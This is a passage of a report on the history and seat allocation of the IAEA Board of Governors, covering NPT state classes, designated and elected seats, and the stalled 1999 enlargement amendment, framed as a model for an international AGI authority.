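# Unequal voice in the IAEA Board of Governors and what it means for an international AGI authority

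## The IAEA, the Non-Proliferation Treaty and their two classes of state

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) is an intergovernmental organisation in Vienna with about 180 member states. It helps countries use nuclear technology for electricity, medicine and farming, and it checks that nuclear material in civilian use does not go into weapons. Its 35-member Board of Governors makes most of its important decisions. Some states sit on the Board every year because they lead in nuclear technology, while most others wait years for a two-year seat. Much of the Agency's inspection work is based on a separate agreement, the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, which divides its parties into five states with nuclear weapons and a large majority that have promised never to acquire them.

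Since 2023 this arrangement has also been a model for proposals to govern artificial intelligence. Carnegie Endowment's *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence* (2024) recounts that three founders of OpenAI, the American company behind ChatGPT, proposed an "IAEA for superintelligence efforts" in spring 2023, and that the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, soon supported the idea. Others preferred the UN's climate science panel or its civil aviation body as a model, and by March 2024 Carnegie's researchers thought the search for any single institution had faded. The IAEA is still one of the most familiar templates for an international authority over artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI able to do most intellectual work at least as well as people. An authority that adopted the IAEA's system of inspectors might also adopt its division of votes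 and duties.

### What the Agency is for

The United Nations first tried to bring atomic energy under international control in 1946, through a commission that it dissolved in 1952 after six years of nearly fruitless debate over what inspectors could see and measure. In his "Atoms for Peace" speech to the General Assembly on 8 December 1953, the American president, Dwight Eisenhower, described the danger of nuclear war and the possible benefits of civilian uses of atomic energy, and called for an atomic energy agency "under the aegis of the United Nations" (quoted in University of Vienna, *Eisenhower's Atoms for Peace Speech, 1953*). *A Long and Tiresome Journey* (Mayhew, 2026), a history of the Board drawn from the Agency's archives, describes the negotiations that followed. The United States prepared a draft with seven other states and sent it to the Soviet Union in July 1955. Twelve states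 reworked the text in Washington in 1956, a conference of 86 states considered it in New York that autumn, and the Statute entered into force on 29 July 1957.

The IAEA Statute gives the Agency two main tasks. The first is to spread the peaceful use of atomic energy, with particular regard for what the Statute calls "the under-developed areas of the world". The second is to ensure, as far as it can, that its help does not serve any military purpose. It does this through safeguards, which are the accounting, monitoring and inspection it uses to check that nuclear material stays in peaceful use.

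Under the Statute alone, the IAEA applies safeguards to material, equipment and services that it has supplied or supervised. It applies them to anything else only if a state, or the parties to an arrangement between states, ask it to. The drafters expected the Agency to hold nuclear material and distribute it to approved projects, with inspectors following the material, but this supply role never grew large. Joining the IAEA therefore does not oblige a country to open all its nuclear plants to inspection. The Non-Proliferation Treaty later imposed that general obligation, but on only one class of state.

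### The two governing bodies

All members meet once a year in the General Conference, where each has one vote. The Conference admits new members, approves the budget, approves the choice of Director General (the head of the Agency's staff) and elects 22 members of the Board. The outgoing Board designates the other members, 13 in practice, from the states it judges most advanced in nuclear technology.

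The Board runs the Agency. It meets when it chooses, controls the Director General and the staff, and decides nearly everything by a simple majority of those voting, though the size of the budget requires a two-thirds majority. Each member has one vote and nobody has a veto. The General Conference can debate any matter within the Statute and make recommendations, but its means of correcting the Board are weak. It can send a budget back with comments and decide questions that the Board refers to it. It generally approves the reports that the Agency must send to the United Nations, but a report that a state has broken its safeguards obligations does not need its approval.

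Mayhew finds that many states in the 1956 negotiations argued for a General Conference standing above the Board, and for a Board on which elected members would outweigh designated ones. They got neither at the time. The first Board had 23 members, most of them designated, and elected members came to outnumber designated ones only after amendments enlarged it.

### The Non-Proliferation Treaty in four steps

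The treaty opened for signature on 1 July 1968 and entered into force in 1970. The UN Office for Disarmament Affairs (UNODA) publishes its text as *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*. The treaty has only eleven articles, and four elements make up most of its structure.

Article IX of the treaty defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that "manufactured and exploded" a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. Five countries meet this definition, though the article does not list them: the United States (first test in 1945), the Soviet Union, now Russia (1949), the United Kingdom (1952), France (1960) and China (1964). The treaty treats every other country as a non-weapon state, even if it has built nuclear weapons since. India tested a device in 1974, so it remains a non-weapon state under the treaty regardless of any later tests.

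Under Article I of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, weapon states promise not to give nuclear weapons to anyone or help a non-weapon state make them. Under Article II, non-weapon states promise not to receive nuclear weapons, make them or seek help in making them. These promises are unequal, since Article I does not stop a weapon state from keeping or enlarging its arsenal. Article III requires each non-weapon state to accept IAEA safeguards on all nuclear material in its peaceful activities, under an agreement with the Agency. Weapon states have no such duty, and the inspections they do allow rest on separate offers of their own. All parties may export nuclear material and specialised equipment to a non-weapon state only if safeguards cover the material, but the article attaches no such condition to exports to a weapon state.

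**The right to peaceful use.** Article IV recognises an "inalienable right" of all parties to develop nuclear energy for peaceful purposes "without discrimination", so long as they respect Articles I and II. Parties able to help must co-operate in spreading civilian applications, especially in non-weapon states and with regard for developing regions. This is the main material benefit a state receives for giving up nuclear weapons and admitting inspectors. The article does not list technologies, and governments have long disagreed over how far it protects uranium enrichment, which can produce reactor fuel or, taken further, material for a weapon.

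Under Article VI of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, each party undertakes to negotiate "in good faith" on ending the nuclear arms race at an early date and on nuclear disarmament. In practice this duty falls on the states that have nuclear arsenals. The article sets no deadline for results, and the treaty provides no inspectors to verify progress. Article III, by contrast, gave the original non-weapon parties 180 days from the treaty's entry into force to begin negotiating their safeguards agreements, and required each agreement to be in force within eighteen months of the start of talks.

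The two classes can be read as a temporary measure to hold the number of nuclear-armed states at five and then reduce it. The text partly supports this reading, because the treaty originally ran for 25 years, after which a conference had to decide its future. On 11 May 1995 the parties extended it indefinitely. The disarmament duty remained, but the non-weapon states no longer had a renewal vote at which they could make the treaty's continuation depend on progress on disarmament.

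Amending the Non-Proliferation Treaty is harder still. An amendment needs the approval of a majority of all parties, including all five weapon states and every other party that sits on the IAEA Board when the proposal is circulated. Ratification follows a similar rule. A Board seat therefore lets a party block changes to a separate agreement, and a state that keeps its seat year after year keeps that power.

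The parties to the Non-Proliferation Treaty hold a conference every five years to review how it is working, and by custom they try to agree on a final document by consensus. The conferences of 2015, 2022 and 2026 all failed to produce one. According to the Arms Control Association's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (2026), one important obstacle at the most recent conference was a sentence stating that Iran "can never seek, develop or acquire any nuclear weapons". Iran rejected the sentence and also objected that the draft no longer condemned American and Israeli attacks on its safeguarded nuclear sites.

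### The states outside the treaty

Nearly every state has joined the treaty, but four nuclear-armed states are outside it. India, Israel and Pakistan never signed. North Korea joined in 1985 and announced its withdrawal in 2003, though some parties still dispute the withdrawal's legal effect. These four and the five weapon states are the world's nine nuclear-armed countries, and together they held 12,241 warheads in January 2025. Russia and the United States had about 90 per cent of them, according to figures from a Stockholm research institute cited in Geo News' *UN nuclear nonproliferation talks fail after four weeks of negotiations* (2026).

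Article X of the Non-Proliferation Treaty allows a party to withdraw if it decides that extraordinary events have put its supreme interests at risk. It must give three months' notice to the other parties and the UN Security Council and state its reasons. Iran was still a party in mid-November 2026, but a withdrawal bill had been before its parliament since late March. On 12 November, its Assembly of Experts, the clerical body that chooses the Supreme Leader, asked the authorities to study withdrawal, according to La Nouvelle Tribune's *Nucléaire en Iran* (2026).

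### The Security Council veto

The IAEA has no means of coercion beyond its own membership. Its Statute requires it to notify the UN Security Council when a question touches international peace and security. Under Chapter V of the United Nations Charter, the Council has fifteen members. China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States are permanent members, and the other ten serve two-year terms and cannot stand for immediate re-election. All UN members must carry out the Council's decisions. Any decision that is not procedural needs nine votes and can be vetoed by any permanent member.

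The five permanent members of the UN Security Council are also the treaty's five nuclear-weapon states, but their veto does not legally derive from having nuclear weapons. Governments signed the UN Charter in June 1945, three weeks before the first nuclear test, and gave the permanent seats to the leading powers on the winning side of the war. The two lists also differed when the Non-Proliferation Treaty opened for signature. The Charter still names the Republic of China, whose government on Taiwan held the Chinese seat until 1971, but the government in Beijing had tested a weapon in 1964. A permanent member would keep its veto if it disarmed, and no other state would gain a permanent seat by building a nuclear arsenal.

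A permanent member can also use its veto to protect itself or a friendly country. The Charter requires a party to a dispute to abstain when the Council votes on recommendations for settling it peacefully, but not when it votes on sanctions or military measures. On 9 September 2026 the IAEA Board voted by 23 to 3, with eight abstentions, to report Iran to the Council for breaching its obligations. Russia and China voted against but could not block the decision, because each has only one vote on the Board. In the Council either of them can veto a resolution, and for that reason The Straits Times' *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UN Security Council* described concrete action as unlikely.

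### The Non-Aligned Movement

Many of the states with the least weight in this system act together through the Non-Aligned Movement (NAM), a group of about 120 mostly developing countries founded during the Cold War by governments unwilling to join either bloc. In its Vienna chapter, members' diplomats agree on common positions and joint statements for meetings of the Board and the General Conference. The chapter is not part of the IAEA and has no vote, so its influence depends on how many members vote for the common position when a question is decided by majority.

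The Non-Aligned Movement's membership differs from the treaty's class of unarmed states. None of the treaty's five recognised nuclear-weapon states belongs to it, but India, Pakistan and North Korea, which all have nuclear weapons, do. Iran is also a member. The Movement is active in the treaty's meetings too. At the 2026 review conference, it nominated Iran for one of the largely ceremonial vice-presidencies, and the Arms Control Association reports that the United States led a lengthy objection on the opening day.

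### Votes, duties and exposure to enforcement

Complaints that the nuclear order is unfair often run together three inequalities that have different legal sources and would need different remedies.

Members' unequal say in IAEA decisions comes from the agency's Statute. Article IV proclaims the "sovereign equality" of all members, but Article VI reserves places on the Board for the technologically advanced, whether or not they have nuclear weapons. Complaints about this inequality are older than the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Mayhew quotes Denmark's comments on the first draft of the Statute, which warned of "a new division of nations into groups of unequal status", and an Indian delegate who feared in 1956 that a few industrial countries would dominate the Board and create a colonial situation for the atomic age.

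The Non-Proliferation Treaty creates the inequality in duties. Its cut-off date determines what each state must give up and what it must let inspectors see. Giving Africa or Asia more seats on the Board would not put any more American or Russian reactors under inspection.

States are unequally exposed to enforcement when others accuse them of a breach. Part of this inequality follows from unequal duties, because a state that never promised to place all its nuclear material under safeguards cannot break that promise. The rest comes from the UN Charter. Even if the five weapon states accepted full safeguards, each could still use its Security Council veto to block sanctions against itself.

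A country can rank high on one of these measures and low on another. Japan sits on the Board every year, but it must keep all its nuclear material under safeguards and has no veto on the Security Council. Iran has the same duties and no regular seat on the Board, though two permanent members of the Security Council may protect it from sanctions. India has nuclear weapons, has sat on the Board since 1957 and has accepted none of the treaty's obligations, but it has no veto.

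## How the Board's 35 seats are filled

Article VI of the IAEA Statute sets the rules for both kinds of seat on the Board of Governors. Designated seats last one year and elected seats last two. Three amendments since 1957 produced the present rules.

### Designation by the outgoing Board

Each year, at least sixty days before the General Conference meets, the Board picks the ten members it considers "most advanced" in nuclear technology. The Statute counts producing source materials, chiefly natural uranium and thorium, as part of that technology. It also divides the world into eight areas: North America; Latin America; Western Europe; Eastern Europe; Africa; the Middle East and South Asia; South East Asia and the Pacific; and the Far East. If none of the ten comes from a given area, the Board adds that area's most advanced member.

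The number of designated seats therefore depends on where the ten leaders are. It could range from ten, if they came from all eight areas, to seventeen, if they all came from one. In practice they cover five areas and the Board adds three more states, which makes thirteen.

The area rule can favour a state with a modest nuclear industry over one with a large one. South Korea has many power reactors, but the Board has not placed it among the ten leaders, and China and Japan already represent the Far East. It therefore has to wait for an elected seat, such as the one it won in 2021, according to ANS's *Eleven countries newly elected to IAEA board* (2021). Australia has no power reactors but sits every year, presumably because the Board must designate a state from South East Asia and the Pacific.

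The Statute contains no test for "most advanced". Mayhew records that an expert group set up in 1995 found "a fair measure of support" for a list of criteria but could not agree on how to weight them. The Board also no longer reveals which states it ranked among the ten and which it added to represent an area. It last did so for the first General Conference, in 1957.

The General Conference does not vote on these choices. In the IAEA's one-page notice *Election of Members of the Board of Governors* (2025), the Board simply "desires to inform" the Conference of the thirteen states it has designated for 2025–26.

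A state's conduct is not one of the criteria either. When the Board designated members for 2026–27 in June 2026, the European Union called it "unacceptable" that Russia, a designated member, was violating the territorial integrity of another IAEA member. But the EU took note of the decision and acknowledged that it was based on Article VI, according to EEAS's *EU Statement on Agenda item 8* (2026).

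### Election by area

Of the 22 seats that the General Conference fills, 20 have a fixed area: five for Latin America, four each for Western Europe and Africa, three for Eastern Europe, two for the Middle East and South Asia, and one each for South East Asia and the Pacific and for the Far East. Each of the other two is open to three areas. One goes to a state from the Middle East and South Asia, South East Asia and the Pacific, or the Far East, and the other goes to a state from Africa, the Middle East and South Asia, or South East Asia and the Pacific.

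North America has no elected seat, but the United States and Canada have sat on the Board by designation. Africa is guaranteed five seats, four elected and one designated. It gets a sixth only when a floating seat goes to an African state or the Board designates a second one, although a press release from Angola's embassy in Vienna, reproduced in allAfrica's *Angola Elected Atomic Energy Agency Board Member* (2026), describes six seats as "reserved" for the continent.

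The General Conference fills eleven elected seats each September. A state that finishes an elected term cannot be elected for the next one. This rule applies only to elected seats, so the Board can designate the same state immediately, and a state that gives up a designated seat can stand for election immediately. Belgium, for example, had a designated seat for 2024–25. The Netherlands took that seat for 2025–26, and the General Conference elected Belgium for 2025–27.

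Article VI does not explain how an area chooses its candidates. Mayhew finds that, by custom, the members of each area group decide among themselves whose turn it is, and every group has its own procedure. In 2025 the Philippines stood as the agreed candidate of the Far East group, according to *Philippines Elected to International Nuclear Body*. The Conference does not have to follow a group's wishes, and in 1957 it passed over Morocco, the second candidate from what was then a joint area of Africa and the Middle East. But if each group puts forward only as many candidates as it has seats, the groups effectively choose the members.

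The Conference cannot elect a state that no area group has admitted, because all 22 elected seats, including the two that float, belong to an area or a set of areas. The IAEA's staff do not assign states to areas, and no group has to accept an applicant, even a neighbour. Mayhew counts twelve such "arealess" members in September 2026. The wording of Article VI would still allow the Board to designate one of them among the ten technological leaders, because those places are not tied to areas, but this would help only a state with an exceptionally advanced nuclear industry.

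### The Board from September 2026

The General Conference filled eleven seats on 17 September 2026. Yicai's *国际原子能机构新增11个理事会成员国* (2026) and Kommersant's *МАГАТЭ выбрало 11 новых стран в Совет управляющих* (2026) give the same eleven names. The new members joined eleven others who were halfway through their terms. Marica's *Romania elected to IAEA Board of Governors for first time since 2010* (2025) lists all eleven of those continuing members. The table shows these 22 members beside the thirteen states the Board designated for the previous year, 2025–26.

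| Area | Designated for 2025–26 | Elected for 2025–27 | Elected for 2026–28 |
|---|---|---|---|
| North America | Canada, United States | – | – |
| Latin America | Brazil | Chile, Peru | Brazil, Honduras, Mexico |
| Western Europe | France, Germany, Netherlands, United Kingdom | Belgium, Portugal | Greece, Sweden |
| Eastern Europe | Russia | Lithuania, Romania | Slovakia |
| Africa | South Africa | Niger, Togo | Angola, Nigeria |
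| Middle East and South Asia | India | Jordan, Saudi Arabia | Kuwait |
| South East Asia and the Pacific | Australia | – | Malaysia, New Zealand |
| Far East | China, Japan | Philippines | – |

The elected members match the Statute's quotas. The Middle East and South Asia has one more seat than its guaranteed two, and South East Asia and the Pacific has one more than its guaranteed one, so these two areas currently hold the floating seats.

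Brazil appears twice because it moved from a designated seat to an elected one in September 2026. Latin America must still have a designated member, most likely Argentina. The two countries have swapped seats before. Brazil had the designated seat and Argentina an elected one in 1957 and 1973, while Argentina had the designated seat and Brazil an elected one in 1963. Both were also on the Board in 2021–22 and 2025–26. Two states that alternate in this way can both sit continuously, even though their area has only one designated seat.

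Most designated members do not need such an arrangement. Australia, Canada, France, India, Japan, Russia (the Soviet Union until 1991), the United Kingdom and the United States had designated seats in 1957, 1963, 1973, 2024 and 2025. South Africa was also designated in all of those years, but the Board replaced it with Egypt in 1977 and did not designate it again until after apartheid ended. Germany had a designated seat by 1973, and China has had one since 1984.

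All ten states that entered the first Board as technological leaders were on the designated list again in 2025, 68 years later. The list changes little from year to year. The only change in 2025 from the list in IAEA's *Election of Members of the Board of Governors* (2024) was that the Netherlands replaced Belgium. None of these states has a legal right to a permanent seat, but as early as 1969 American diplomats described the designated members as "11 de facto permanent members", in a remark that Mayhew found in the Agency's records.

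### How long the other members wait

The Board has grown much more slowly than the IAEA's membership. In 1983 Egypt compared their sizes in 1957, 1963 and 1973, and Mayhew reproduces the figures. The IAEA now has 182 members, after Timor-Leste joined in 2026.

| Year | IAEA members | Seats on the Board | Share of members on the Board | Elected seats | Average time from one elected term to the next |
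|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1957 | 60 | 23 | 38% | 10 | 9 years |
| 1963 | 75 | 25 | 33% | 12 | 10 years |
| 1973 | 103 | 34 | 33% | 22 | 8 years |
| 2026 | 182 | 35 | 19% | 22 | 15 years |

The last column is a simple calculation. Subtracting the thirteen designated states from today's 182 members leaves 169, and these share 22 elected seats, or about 7.7 states to a seat. Each term lasts two years, so if every state took an equal turn, each would start a new term about every fifteen years. It would sit for two of those years and be absent for thirteen. (For 1957 and 1963 the calculation treats all thirteen designated seats as closed to other states, although three of them rotated among a small number of suppliers.)

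The 1973 enlargement kept the Board at a third of the membership, but it shortened the average wait for an elected seat because elected seats rose from 12 to 22 while designated seats fell from 13 to 12. Elected seats have stayed at 22 since then, but almost twice as many states now compete for them. Excluding the twelve states that belong to no area, and so cannot compete, lowers the average wait only to about fourteen years.

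Actual waits vary widely around this average. Romania had served nine terms by 2010 and then waited fifteen years for its tenth. Saudi Arabia finished a term in 2024 and returned a year later, according to OGN News' *Saudi Arabia elected to IAEA Board of Governors* (2025). Colombia and Pakistan, which won seats in 2021, were both on the Board again in 2025–26. Article VI does not require groups to rotate their seats equally. When one state returns early, others in its group must wait longer than the average, and some may never get a turn.

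How long a member waits for a seat also depends on its area. In 1977 Pakistan told the Board that the average interval was over nine years in Africa and in the Middle East and South Asia, and under six years in the other six areas. The IAEA then had 109 members, 41 of them in the two areas with longer intervals. Pakistan's figures fit the membership numbers only if each area's share includes designated seats, which understates the wait for an ordinary member. Without the designated states and their seats, the intervals come to roughly eleven to thirteen years in the two areas and between seven and eight elsewhere.

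A new member lengthens the wait between terms more in some groups than in others. In a group with one guaranteed elected seat, each new member adds two years to everybody's cycle. This applies to the Far East and to South East Asia and the Pacific, though a floating seat can soften the effect. A new member adds half a year in Africa and Western Europe, which have four elected seats each, and less than five months in Latin America, which has five. The Far East group admitted Kazakhstan in late 2025, after Kazakhstan had threatened to run against the Philippines. If the group had only its guaranteed seat, that admission would make each of its other elected members wait two years longer.

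### Voting and the division of powers

Every state on the Board has an equal vote. At least 24 of the 35 members, or two-thirds, must be present for a valid meeting. Decisions made by simple majority need 18 votes if every member takes part, and fewer if some abstain. In the September 2026 vote on Iran, for example, eight states abstained, so 14 votes would have carried the resolution.

The budget requires a two-thirds majority, and the Board can decide by simple majority to require the same for other kinds of question. With all 35 members voting, two-thirds means 24 votes in favour, so any twelve states can block a decision that needs it. The thirteen designated members could do this on their own, but they include China, India, Russia and the United States, which seldom all agree. On questions decided by simple majority, the 22 elected members can outvote the designated ones.

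Members have long cared about the power to block decisions. According to Mayhew, Belgium argued in 1985 that no proposal to enlarge the Board had any chance unless it preserved a "blocking third", though Belgium added that this might be regrettable.

The Board can decide many matters without the General Conference. It approves safeguards agreements, decides whether to support a country's nuclear project and authorises the publication of safety standards. It also elects its own chair and creates its own committees. In 1988 it used its power over committees to open those on technical assistance and the budget to states outside the Board. This let more countries join the preparatory discussions but gave them no vote on the Board.

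Other decisions need both bodies, but the Board usually acts first. The General Conference can refuse to approve a Director General, but it cannot appoint its own candidate. If it sends back a budget, the Board prepares the new version. It can admit a new member only if the Board has recommended that state. The Conference has more independence over amendments to the Statute, which it approves by a two-thirds majority after considering the Board's observations. But an amendment takes effect only when two-thirds of all members have accepted it, and the amendment to enlarge the Board that the Conference approved in 1999 still lacks enough acceptances.

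A vote in the General Conference is therefore a limited substitute for a seat on the Board. For example, a Director General's term is four years and an elected Board seat lasts two, so an elected state has roughly an even chance of being on the Board when it chooses a Director General. A state elected once every fifteen years would take part in that choice about once in thirty years, while the United States and Japan take part every time.

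Over a long period, a designated state casts nearly eight times as many Board votes as the average member without a designated seat. Its diplomats can also follow a dispute from the first report to the final resolution, even when that takes longer than an elected state's term. Supporters have seen this continuity as the purpose of designation. India argued in 1969 that the Agency needed its most advanced members to "participate directly and continuously" in its work, and that geographical representation had to be combined with this need.

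The annual designation protects that continuity because the designated states help decide who will be designated next year. They hold 13 of the 35 votes on the new list and need only five more for a majority if every member votes. Legally, the 22 elected members could refuse to renew any of them and choose another state with a plausible claim to technical leadership, as the Board did to South Africa in 1977. But half of those 22 leave the Board each September, while the designated states usually stay.

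## Why the seats have not been redistributed

Twelve states drafted the formula for the Board in Washington in early 1956: Australia, Belgium, Brazil, Canada, Czechoslovakia, France, India, Portugal, South Africa, the Soviet Union, the United Kingdom and the United States. Eleven of them held designated seats on the first Board a year later. The twelfth, Belgium, took turns with three other producers of nuclear raw material in two of the designated seats.

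The group worked from an American draft for a Board of 16, which gave ten seats to suppliers of nuclear material and technical help and left only six for the General Conference to elect. Mayhew reports that, among governments outside the group, Israel said no major international organisation chose its governing body by "so tortuous a method", Burma feared a monopoly, and Egypt wanted countries that claimed superiority in atomic energy to prove it. Belgium argued that producers had a right to seats because there would be no Agency without them. This was a reasonable argument while the Agency's planned supply role still looked important.

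India warned of "a colonial situation" and also proposed dividing the world into eight areas. The final text guaranteed each area a designated member, and India took the South Asian place. Its defence of continuous membership for advanced states shows that by 1969 it no longer opposed the principle.

At the New York conference that autumn, the twelve defended what they called a "delicate balance". The Philippines wanted to turn three of the designated seats into elected ones but did not press for a vote because it did not want to endanger the new Agency. Egypt, Ethiopia, Indonesia and Syria asked for two guaranteed elected seats for Africa and the Middle East, which were then a single area. Mexico said Latin America would respond with a similar demand. The amendment failed, on a tied vote according to a South African delegate's later account.

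### The enlargements of 1961 and 1970

The same South African delegate described an unwritten understanding that Africa and the Middle East would get one of the three elected seats not assigned to an area, and Latin America the other two. The General Conference broke this understanding at the first election by passing over Morocco. In 1960 the Conference asked the Board to propose a remedy.

The 1961 amendment enlarged the Board from 23 to 25 members by raising the number of elected seats from ten to twelve. It guaranteed three of the elected seats to Latin America and three to Africa and the Middle East. Argentina opposed it because it thought Latin America would lose influence. The General Conference approved the amendment by acclamation but elected no African state in that session or in 1962. As a stopgap, the Board let Ghana and Tunisia take part without a vote, which some governors called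 "second-class membership". The amendment entered into force in February 1963.

The next enlargement followed the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which gave the Agency much more inspection work. In 1968 a UN conference of states without nuclear weapons asked for a Board that reflected the views of a wide range of developing countries. A Board committee considered eight proposals without reaching agreement, and in July 1970 the Board sent five texts to the General Conference without recommending any. The General Conference then voted 54 to 9, with 13 abstentions, for a text supported by Western, Latin American and African governments. The Soviet Union and its allies preferred a smaller Board with fewer Western seats.

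This amendment took effect in 1973. It made Africa a separate area with four elected seats, gave Latin America five, and combined the Middle East and South Asia into one area with two. The Board grew to 34, and for the first time most of its members were elected. The Conference had adopted the amendment by vote, without waiting for consensus.

### Africa's request and China's seat

In 1977 Bangladesh, Egypt, Libya, Nigeria and Pakistan proposed five more elected seats, three for Africa and two for the Middle East and South Asia. Africa then had 25 of the Agency's 109 members, or 23 per cent, but only 15 per cent of the seats. The United Kingdom doubted that a larger Board would stay efficient. The United States argued that technological advancement and financial support should count alongside geography. Niger replied that it would be absurd if the areas with the main uranium producers could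 not make themselves heard.

In 1978 the sponsors reduced their request to one seat for each area, but even that failed to win consensus. For years afterwards the General Conference kept adopting almost the same resolution, asking for more consultations. In 1982 the Board's chair reported that no formula could gain general support and that opinions differed within area groups as well as between them.

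China joined the Agency in 1984. The Board agreed "unanimously and even without any discussion" to recommend an amendment that made room for China among the designated members, and the Conference adopted it the same year. China took its seat at once, although the amendment did not enter into force until 1990.

China's case was easier than the African and Middle Eastern one. China had nuclear weapons and a permanent seat on the Security Council, so few governments could dispute its claim to technological standing. The amendment raised the number of places for technological leaders from nine to ten, which let China join without displacing anyone, and settled in advance who would get the new seat. The African and Middle Eastern request was based on numbers of members, an argument that other areas could also use, and it left open which countries would benefit.

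These differences explain why the decision was quick, but they do not support the claim that the Board was already too large. Nobody objected that a 35th member would make the Board less efficient, and by then the smallest version of the African and Middle Eastern request would have added only two more. Canada cited the new Chinese seat as a reason for delay, questioning whether it was proper to reopen the issue of elected seats so soon afterwards.

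### The search for a formula

Spain tried to avoid bargaining over individual seats. Its 1982 proposal would have enlarged the Board automatically as the Agency's membership grew, and given designated seats to the countries with the greatest nuclear generating capacity. A later version proposed 44 seats, and Italy suggested dividing them differently. Chile objected that the Spanish plan would reduce Latin America's relative weight, and the Soviet Union saw no justification for such radical changes.

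A working group chaired by Brazil met nine times in 1987–88 and examined six ways of sharing out seats:

- the number of member states in each area
- population
- the development of nuclear power
- nuclear research capability
- production of source material
- assessed financial contributions

The group adopted none of these measures. It wrote in its report of the "futility" of making any single factor the test of an ideal Board. Each measure would favour different countries. For instance, counting member states helps Africa, counting population helps the areas that contain China and India, and counting contributions helps rich countries. Article VI refers to both technological advancement and equitable representation but does not rank them, so it gave the group no basis for choosing.

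The obvious alternative was to combine several factors, but that required agreement on their weights. The expert group that the Board set up in 1995 failed to agree on them. Its draft list, printed in the IAEA's *Article VI of the Statute* (1997), has seven headings and dozens of indicators, from reactors and uranium output to patents and training courses. Some indicators conflict, since total generating capacity favours large countries while capacity per person can favour small ones.

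The experts also disagreed about whether to count financial contributions or a state's safeguards and non-proliferation record. The indicators for that record included membership of the Non-Proliferation Treaty and an agreement placing all peaceful nuclear material under safeguards. India would have failed both indicators, and the five weapon states would have failed the second. Applying the indicators strictly could therefore have counted against six of the Board's most permanent members.

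In 1997 the Board's chair, Peter Walker, proposed treating the indicators as guidelines without weights. This would have made the Board's reasons easier to question, but still left the choice to the Board. He combined the guidelines with a Board of 41 seats and a list assigning every member state to an area, all to take effect together or not at all. The 41-seat plan would have abolished the global ranking, given each area a fixed number of designated seats, and lifted the ban on immediate re-election. Morocco had already proposed an amendment, the African Group responded with its own, and the package failed.

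### How the 1999 amendment became stuck

On 1 October 1999 the General Conference finally approved a text proposed by Japan for a Board of 43, with 18 designated and 25 elected members. The campaign had begun in 1977 as a request for elected seats, but the amendment would add only three elected seats and five designated ones. With the IAEA's current 182 members, it would shorten the average time between elected terms from about fifteen years to about thirteen. Some countries would gain more than this average suggests, because countries in developing regions can also be designated, as Brazil, India and South Africa are.

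The amendment has to pass through five steps:

1. A member state submits the text at least 90 days before the General Conference, and the Board gives its observations.
2. The Conference approves it by two-thirds of those voting.
3. Two-thirds of all member states accept it under their own constitutional procedures.
4. The Board adopts a list placing every member state in an area, by 90 per cent of those voting.
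5. The Conference confirms the list, also by 90 per cent of those voting.

The amendment completed the first two steps in 1999. At the third, a government's doing nothing has the same effect as refusing. In June 2025, the amendment had 68 of the 120 acceptances it needed (IAEA, 2025). Niger accepted it in December 2025 and Senegal in April 2026, according to the Dutch government's treaty database (Overheid.nl, *Amendment to article VI, paragraph A, of the Statute*). That brings the total to 70, but the Agency has grown to 182 members, which raises the requirement to 122.

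The amendment was 49 acceptances short in August 2007 and is now 52 short. The acceptance dates in the Dutch database show that 47 states had accepted it by then, when it needed 96. It has since gained 23 acceptances, but the target has risen by 26. Governments acted much faster at the beginning, with 41 acceptances by the end of 2004 and only 29 since. At the pace of the past two decades, the amendment will never enter into force.

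The two votes on the list are a separate obstacle that arose from the dispute over Israel. In July 1998, Kuwait wrote on behalf of the Arab members that they could accept any solution that did not place Israel in the Middle East and South Asia area before a comprehensive peace. Slovenia, which chaired the Board in 1999, proposed the 90 per cent threshold and a requirement that later changes to the list have consensus within any area they affected. These safeguards won the amendment enough support for the Conference to approve it, but they also gave a small minority the power to stop it from taking effect.

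If every member votes, four votes against are enough to defeat the list in the Board, and nineteen are enough in the General Conference. The Middle East and South Asia region alone always has at least three Board seats. When Mayhew asked governments whether a draft list existed, some said that even having one would be too sensitive, while others said there were several.

The September 2026 elections still followed the existing formula. The IAEA's *Amendment to Article VI of the Statute* (2023) shows that every second year since 2007, the Conference has urged members to accept the amendment. It did so again in 2025 and would normally do so next in 2027.

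### States outside every area

The missing list also affects countries that no area group has admitted. In 1997 the Board's chair argued that denying a member any chance of election contradicted the Statute's principle of sovereign equality. His draft list would have solved the problem by assigning countries to areas by geographical proximity, for electoral purposes only.

Kazakhstan made the issue prominent when it told the General Conference in 2021 that it had been trying to join a group for thirty years. In August 2023 it circulated a list of 17 states that belonged to no group, which *Kazakhstan Advocates for Sovereign Equality of IAEA Member States* (The Astana Times, 2023) describes as the first such list in the Agency's history. The following month the Conference adopted its resolution on sovereign equality by 99 votes to 2, with 16 abstentions. The resolution encouraged the groups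 to be flexible but could not make them admit anyone.

An informal group of sympathetic states then suggested penalizing any area group that left an application unanswered. The area group would give up one nomination, once, so that an excluded state could stand for the seat. The informal group also suggested an area for each of the 17. Neither idea gained support.

Kazakhstan had more success by threatening to contest a seat. Just before the General Conference in September 2025, it announced that it would nominate itself for the Far East seat against the Philippines. Other governments feared that the contest would disrupt the meeting. After negotiations on the floor of the hall, the Far East group agreed to admit Kazakhstan and Kyrgyzstan if no member objected before November. Kazakhstan reportedly asked for a separate decision on its own admission, possibly so that any objector would have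 to reject it specifically.

The group admitted Kazakhstan, which the 1997 draft list had placed in the Middle East and South Asia and a later proposal had placed in Eastern Europe. Its shifting placement shows how loosely the areas follow geography.

Bahrain, Brunei, Cambodia and Nepal have also joined groups since 2023, according to Kazakhstan Today's *IAEA Board of Governors Supports Kazakhstan’s Efforts* (2026). Twelve of the original 17 countries still have no group: Fiji, Israel, Kyrgyzstan, Laos, Palau, Papua New Guinea, Samoa, Tajikistan, Tonga, Turkmenistan, Uzbekistan and Vanuatu. Only Israel, Turkmenistan and Uzbekistan among them have accepted the 1999 amendment.

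Existing members of a group have a practical reason to refuse newcomers, who could lengthen their wait for a seat. Israel's exclusion also has a political cause. In 1996 Morocco's ambassador compared it with South Africa's, which the African Group kept out during apartheid and welcomed back afterwards. Iran and Pakistan objected to a statement that every member should belong to an area, because they thought it was meant to benefit Israel.

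### The case for a small expert Board

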